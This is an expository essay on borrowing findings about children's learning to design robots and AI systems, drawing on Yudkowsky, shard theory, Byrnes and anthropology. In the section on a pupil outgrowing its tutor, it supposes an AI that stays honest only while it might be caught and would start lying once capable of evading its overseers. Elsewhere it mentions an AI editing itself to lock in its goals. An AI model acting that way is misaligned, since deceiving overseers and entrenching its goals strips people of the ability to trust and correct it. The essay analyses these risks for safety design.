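| All towers | 1,000 | 30% | 80% | 77% |

Robot A has the better average, and its maker could truthfully advertise that teaching raised its success rate by 50 points. But it does worse with a mistaken tutor than it did before any teaching, so it is probably following instructions without checking them. When the tutor leaves, its success rate returns to the original 30%. With 100 towers, chance could move that figure by about nine points either way, so a gain as large as robot B's would still have been visible. If practice alone would have changed nothing, each correction gave robot B a lasting improvement of 0.2 points and robot A none.

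Robot A has the better average because the tutor was present and right for 80% of the towers. In a home where she is present for 20% of the towers and wrong for 10% of those, robot A would succeed 41% of the time and robot B 72%.

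## Where the comparison with children breaks down

Suppose robot B does as well in real homes as it did in its test. Its designers might credit the studies of children they drew on, but they could have borrowed either a good solution to a problem that children and robots share or a mechanism, meaning some part of how children work. A mechanism that exists only in children may not help a robot.

Children and robots both have to work out what a teacher's demonstration implies. With the squeaking toy, a helpful adult who seemed to know the toy showed one function, and the children concluded that it probably had no others. That conclusion depends on what the teacher knows and wants, not on anything peculiar to a child's brain, so a robot with the same evidence and the same beliefs about its teacher should reach it too. Eye contact may be different because infants may have a built-in response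 to it, though psychologists still dispute this. A robot wouldn't acquire such a response by having a camera for people to look into.

The anthropologist Michelle Kline, in *Much to learn about teaching* (2015), separates four ways of explaining a behaviour: how it works, how it develops in an individual, how it evolved, and what it is for. Two learners can behave in ways that serve the same purpose but differ in the other three respects. Kline's *How to learn about teaching* (2015) counts ants and meerkats among the animals that teach, although they have no human-like theory of mind. Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe showed in 2006 that adult meerkats give young pups dead scorpions and older pups live ones. The adults respond to the pups' begging calls, which change with age. When the researchers played recordings of older pups' calls, the adults brought young pups more live prey. A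 program that shortens its hints as a language model improves also matches difficulty to skill, but by completely different means.

### A lever with nothing behind it

In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the idea of raising a machine like a child. He describes a television show in which a captain takes a lever from an alien ship that can pass through asteroids and brings it back to his own ship, which can then do the same. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery it controlled. Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake when they propose to make an AI kind by giving it loving parents, without also building the machinery that makes children respond to parental love.

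His argument relies on a point from biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has thick fur, because it must also sense the cold and connect those sensors to its fur. Anyone who sees only the cold and then the fur may overlook this machinery. Similarly, a child who becomes kind after a kind upbringing needs evolved machinery that responds to upbringing in this way. The response can also differ from the input. For example, children who grow up hearing a mixture of makeshift languages end up speaking a language with a proper grammar.

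Yudkowsky argues that an AI designed to make as many paperclips as possible would still want paperclips after a happy childhood. He adds that it would be easier to build an AI that is kind regardless of its upbringing than one that becomes kind only if it is raised well.

The argument applies to more than kindness. Praise changed the wheeled robot trained with COACH only because its designers had written a rule for turning praise into a change of policy. When people praised an empty bowl to make Sophie pick it up, the praise couldn't work as they intended because nobody had programmed that response. The objection doesn't apply to most of the agents in earlier sections, since a signal had no effect on them until their designers programmed a response to it. Designers go wrong when they expect a signal to do more than the program allows, for example when they assume that a robot will become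 loyal to a family that praises it warmly.

Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would have to write every childlike response, and he ridiculed the idea of coding a sullen teenager line by line. That assumption has not held up, because language models have learned from human writing to apologise when users scold them, without anyone programming the apology. A model could pick up sullenness from novels in the same way. Many of the methods parents use therefore now produce some response in a model, but the process behind it may not work as it does in a child. A child who apologises may feel bad enough to behave differently the next day, whereas a model's apology may have no effect after the conversation ends.

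### Do people learn their values?

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that human upbringing is good evidence about how to train AI. In their account, shard theory, genes don't write a person's values into the brain. *The heritability of human values*, a critique of the theory, quotes them calling values "contextually activated heuristics" that grew out of "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry". For example, a girl who shares a biscuit and enjoys her friend's smile becomes slightly more likely to share in similar situations. Thousands of such events could add up to caring about friends. If the theory is right, people acquire values by something like reinforcement learning, and they are the best available example of such learning producing minds that care about others.

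On the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope said shard theorists weren't trying to recreate a childhood for AI because existing training methods already resembled the brain's learning closely enough. He also welcomed some of the differences. A person can think privately about moral philosophy and come away with different values, whereas GPT-4 changed only when its developers trained it on text they could inspect. That advantage is smaller for agents that keep their own notes. Pope also acknowledged that the theory had explained the similarity between brains and AI training afterwards rather than predicting it.

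Steven Byrnes uses neuroscience to study how to make a future brain-like AI safe. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), he says he thinks that people learn their goals during their lives, but also that genes predict much of their personalities and that upbringing makes little difference short of abuse or neglect. This combination may seem odd, since parents might be expected to have more influence on values that people learn.

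These claims are compatible if genes influence what each person finds rewarding. A boy may do what his parents want while they are there to reward him, then move away and do what suits him. Similarly, the robot sorted jar lids while the woman gave it points, then went back to building towers when the points stopped.

Byrnes therefore puts more weight on innate drives than on upbringing. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (revised January 2026), he proposes that an AI would need both suitable social instincts and suitable experience to end up with good values. He points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, and some of these attempts ended in terrible injuries. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* supports part of his case by arguing that evolution probably gave the brain many specialised training signals, each suited to something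 the animal needs to learn.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes identifies two human drives worth imitating in AI. One rewards believing that a friend is happy, and the other rewards believing that a friend thinks well of you. He would leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights. Even the good drives could go wrong in a powerful machine. An AI with only the first might strap everyone down and drug them into bliss. Byrnes calls designing such rewards an unsolved problem. He is writing about a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does, not today's language models.

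Yudkowsky, Pope and Byrnes disagree about how much machinery evolution had to build, but none of them expects a kind upbringing to work by itself. A designer who wants to copy a parenting practice should first identify the reward or learning rule through which it will affect the agent.

### Children who learn without lessons

Most of the experiments in earlier sections took place in societies where adults often give children lessons. Anthropologists who work elsewhere describe childhoods with very few lessons. Kline reports that David Lancy and Annette Grove found a "near total absence" of adults teaching by explanation, and could cite only three examples from the ethnographic literature on non-Western societies. In *Learning Without Lessons*, Lancy contrasts Indigenous ways of learning with the Western style of parenting and teaching that is spreading worldwide. In a passage that Byrnes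 quotes, Lancy says that direct instruction is rare and mostly serves to manage children's behaviour, not to teach them skills they need to survive.

Barbara Rogoff and colleagues have studied how children learn in many Indigenous communities of the Americas, where children are present while adults work. The children watch closely, listen in and help where they can. *Third-Party Attention Across Generations of Guatemalan Mayan Children* (2026) measures one part of this, the attention children pay to events not meant for them. During a home visit, mothers helped toddlers operate nine unfamiliar objects while an older child, aged three to six, was nearby and had not been told to join in. Researchers coded the older child's attention in five-second segments.

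Thirty years ago, the Mayan children paid attention to what was going on around them about twice as often as middle-class European American children did. Children from the same 22 extended families now do so about 10% less than the earlier generation, and spend more time on their own activities. Over those years, schooling in their town increased and families became smaller. The children still pay much more attention to other people's activities than the European American children did. The study can't isolate the cause of the change, but it suggests that learning by watching depends partly on how families live.

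Kline argues that much of the dispute about whether teaching is universal comes from using one word for different things.

| Approach | What counts as teaching | Who teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Based on intentions | Behaviour intended to help someone learn | Humans only |
| Based on culture | Explicit lessons like those in Western classrooms | Mainly Western societies |
| Based on function | Behaviour that evolved to help others learn | Humans and some other animals |

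Among the Warao, a father building a canoe explains little, but he corrects his son's hand and teaches him to cope with the wrist pain the adze causes. Lancy and Grove don't count this as teaching, though someone who defined teaching by intention would. Kline prefers a functional definition and sorts teaching by the obstacle it removes. If a child needs to see a task up close, an adult can teach by putting up with her. Women cooking in Fiji sometimes stop work while children put their hands in the bowls, and Kline found that adults there tolerated all the children's physical intrusions. If a task is too hard or dangerous for a child to practise alone, an adult can create an opportunity to practise it. One uncle helped a four-year-old haul water from a well, although this took longer and spilled much more water than if he had done it himself.

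A definition this broad makes it easier to find teaching everywhere. Kline herself notes that no one has systematically shown teaching to occur in every society, and *Charting a middle course* reports that researchers have no agreed way of studying learning across cultures. But the evidence is strong enough that we shouldn't assume adults normally teach children by catching their eye and naming an object.

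A robot that learned only when someone addressed it would copy the habits of some families and ignore most of what happened around it. The Fijian examples suggest two easy ways to help a robot learn without giving it lessons. The woman could let the robot come close while she cooks, and give it a small part of the real job, such as fetching the jars. Watching won't be enough by itself. Researchers who favour informal learning assume the child is already interested and wants to belong. A robot has no such interest unless its designers supply one, perhaps by using the earlier section's calculation of when watching someone is worth the time.

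### Trillions of words

In 2023, the psychologist Michael Frank estimated that large language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a child. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on roughly the amount of language a child encounters, assumed that children encounter 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which is about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. A child hearing 7 million words a year would need about 1.6 million years to hear that many.

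Children also learn things in a different order from language models. An infant can follow someone's gaze and grasp a cup before it can say "cup". The block-stacking agent DECSTR followed this order, learning to build before it learned any sentences. A language model is trained on text about cups, promises and lies before it has done anything, and its developers train it to pursue goals later. Because that text also describes lessons, the model can recognize one without eye contact. Studies of how infants begin to learn are therefore more relevant to a robot without language than to a language model. Studies of how children deal with an ambiguous lesson may be relevant to both, since a model that can process every word of "use the wide one" may still fail to identify the right block.

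Training a model on simple material before difficult material, as children tend to learn, doesn't always help. Many teams tried it in the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, and the organisers found these attempts largely unsuccessful. In the competition's tests, the winning entries beat some models trained on trillions of words, despite learning from no more than 100 million. This was largely because of a better architecture, not more childlike teaching.

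In 2023, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, together with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, argued that language models are very good at imitation, which passes on what people already know, while children also discover new things. In one of their experiments, participants had to choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler is more like a compass, but only the teapot would help. In tasks like this, children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time and adults 95%. The language models' scores ranged from about 8% to 75%.

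Those models are now several generations old. A later experiment used a machine that lights up when someone puts the right blocks on it. Sometimes any one of these blocks is enough, and sometimes it takes two together. Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models readily worked out the first kind of rule but often missed the second, even when the evidence for it was just as good. Adults have the same bias, but Christopher Lucas and colleagues found in 2014 that young children are more open to the second kind. The models' bias shrank considerably when GX-Chen's team had them list possible rules and eliminate those that didn't fit.

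The broader claim that models can't discover things no longer holds. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The best previous method, known since 1969, needed 49. Newer systems have gone much further in mathematics. AlphaEvolve did more than imitate, because language models proposed programs and an automatic checker scored them. This fits Gopnik's view that discovery requires testing ideas against the world, though a machine can evidently do that testing.

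A household robot usually has no automatic checker, and it can't make thousands of failed attempts with someone's dishes. Children may still be useful models of how to explore efficiently, because they can learn a good deal about a new toy by handling it for two minutes.

### A pupil that may outgrow its tutor

A three-year-old knows less than its tutor, can't overpower her and depends on her for food. Teaching methods that work on children may rely on this without anyone noticing. The inference about the squeaking toy, for instance, assumes that the teacher knows everything the toy can do. Suppose she does with probability k, and otherwise knows only about the squeak. If the toy has several functions, the probability that she shows only one is

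0.1 · k + 1 · (1 − k)

If the learner starts at even odds and k is 1, it ends up 91% sure that there is nothing else to find, as in the earlier calculation. It ends up 65% sure if k is 0.5, and 55% sure if k is 0.2. An AI system that has read the manuals for ten thousand toys should often be near the bottom of this range, so it should learn little from what its tutor leaves out.

Copying also makes teaching mistakes more serious. A father who teaches his daughter a wrong rule misleads one child, but a company that trains the same rule into a model and installs it in 100,000 robots repeats the mistake in all of them. Unwanted traits can also pass from one model to another, even through data that looks harmless. Copying has advantages too. Byrnes suggests that ten copies could each talk to a different person for an hour and then merge what they had learned.

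Byrnes also doubts that raising an AI in a family would be practical. If a brain-like AI ran 1,000 times as fast as a person, it could go through 20 years of experience in about a week. Adding 5,000 hours of live conversation would increase that to more than half a year, and developers who skipped the conversation would get ahead. He thinks the AI could instead learn mostly by watching people, including on sped-up video.

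The greatest worry about an AI system's power is that its honesty may depend on the risk of being caught. Suppose a liar gains 1 point from a lie and loses 50 if it is exposed. The liar then gains on average only if the chance of exposure is below 2%. Small children lie poorly, so their chance of being caught is rarely that low, but it might be for a system that understands its overseers better than they understand it. If the risk of exposure were all that kept the system honest, it would pass every honesty test while it was weak and start lying once it was capable enough to avoid being caught.

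In his 2026 notes, Byrnes uses an imaginary dialogue to argue both sides of whether good motives can survive a huge difference in power. The pessimist points out that people often behave badly when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist answers that people also take pride in being honest, and that this pride can work even when nobody is watching. For example, someone might try to live up to a fictional hero, who can't catch them lying. Byrnes concludes that motives of this kind can survive, but only if designers set them up in the right way. Many people care about animals that have no power over them, which supports the optimist, but many others care very little. These human examples show that such concern is possible, but they don't show that training will reliably produce it.

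An AI's early lessons may also fade. Byrnes argues that a machine that keeps learning after deployment will gradually settle into whatever its own rewards and the real world favour, as grown-up children do, so designers should start by assuming that its "childhood" won't matter. But he notes that children from very different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and that severe neglect can do lasting damage. He adds that an AI might take irreversible steps early on, or edit itself in ways that lock in its early goals. A language model whose weights stay fixed after training keeps its early lessons by default. Fading is a more serious problem for agents that keep changing their own weights or notes, which are also the most teachable agents.

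### Does a working robot confirm the theory?

A robot based on a theory of how children learn may succeed even if the theory is wrong, so its success may not be evidence for the theory. Suppose a theory holds that infants assume adults are trying to help them, and a robot with this assumption learns quickly from helpful tutors. The assumption is useful whenever it is true, so the robot would probably have succeeded whether or not infants make the same assumption. If the probability of success was 0.9 either way, then by Bayes' rule, the success should not change confidence in the theory.

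A teaching method that fails with children may still work for AI agents. Adjustable hints help to train language models, even though a similar rule made no difference to three-year-olds in the 2025 replication.

But a working model can still help psychology by showing that a supposedly necessary ingredient isn't necessary. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on 61 hours of video and nearby speech, recorded by a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. When tested with a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had no built-in rules about what words tend to mean, so a learner can match at least some words to objects without such rules, though this doesn't show that the child learned this way.

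A model can also predict something about children that nobody has yet tested. Silverstein tested one such prediction, about gaze following, with infants. The prediction could have been wrong no matter how well the model worked, so its success counts as evidence about children.

### Deciding whether to use a finding

A designer who is considering a finding about children can work through these steps:

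1. **Check the finding.** Look for a repeat with enough children, preferably including some from another culture. If there isn't one, treat the finding as a suggestion.
2. **Describe the problem without mentioning children.** "Choose between two informants who disagree" is a problem any learner might have. If no such description is possible, the finding is probably about a mechanism.
3. **Check that the agent has this problem.** A language model that can read the words "this is a lesson" has less need of eye contact.
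4. **List what the child's solution relies on.** This might be curiosity, a wish to please, or a tutor who knows more. Build a substitute for each missing part, or give up the idea.
5. **Change the balance of power.** Work out what happens if the agent knows more than its tutor, no longer needs her or passes the lesson on to thousands of copies.
6. **Test it against a plain alternative.** Compare the agent with one that gets equal practice but lacks the borrowed feature, and keep the feature only if it helps.

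An idea that fails the first step can still be worth trying if there is an independent engineering reason for it, as there was for adjustable hints.

Some children learn a lot from events not meant for them. Researchers have observed this in two generations of the same Mayan families, though in only one town. A household robot constantly faces the same problem of learning from people who are busy with something else. Children watch because they are interested in family life, but the robot needs some other reason, such as an estimate of how much practice watching would save. It also needs limits, because a machine that records everything around it and shares what it learns with other copies threatens privacy in a way that a four-year-old doesn't. To test whether watching helps, the designer could give two identical robots the same lessons and amount of practice, let only one watch between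 lessons, and compare how well they set the table after a month.
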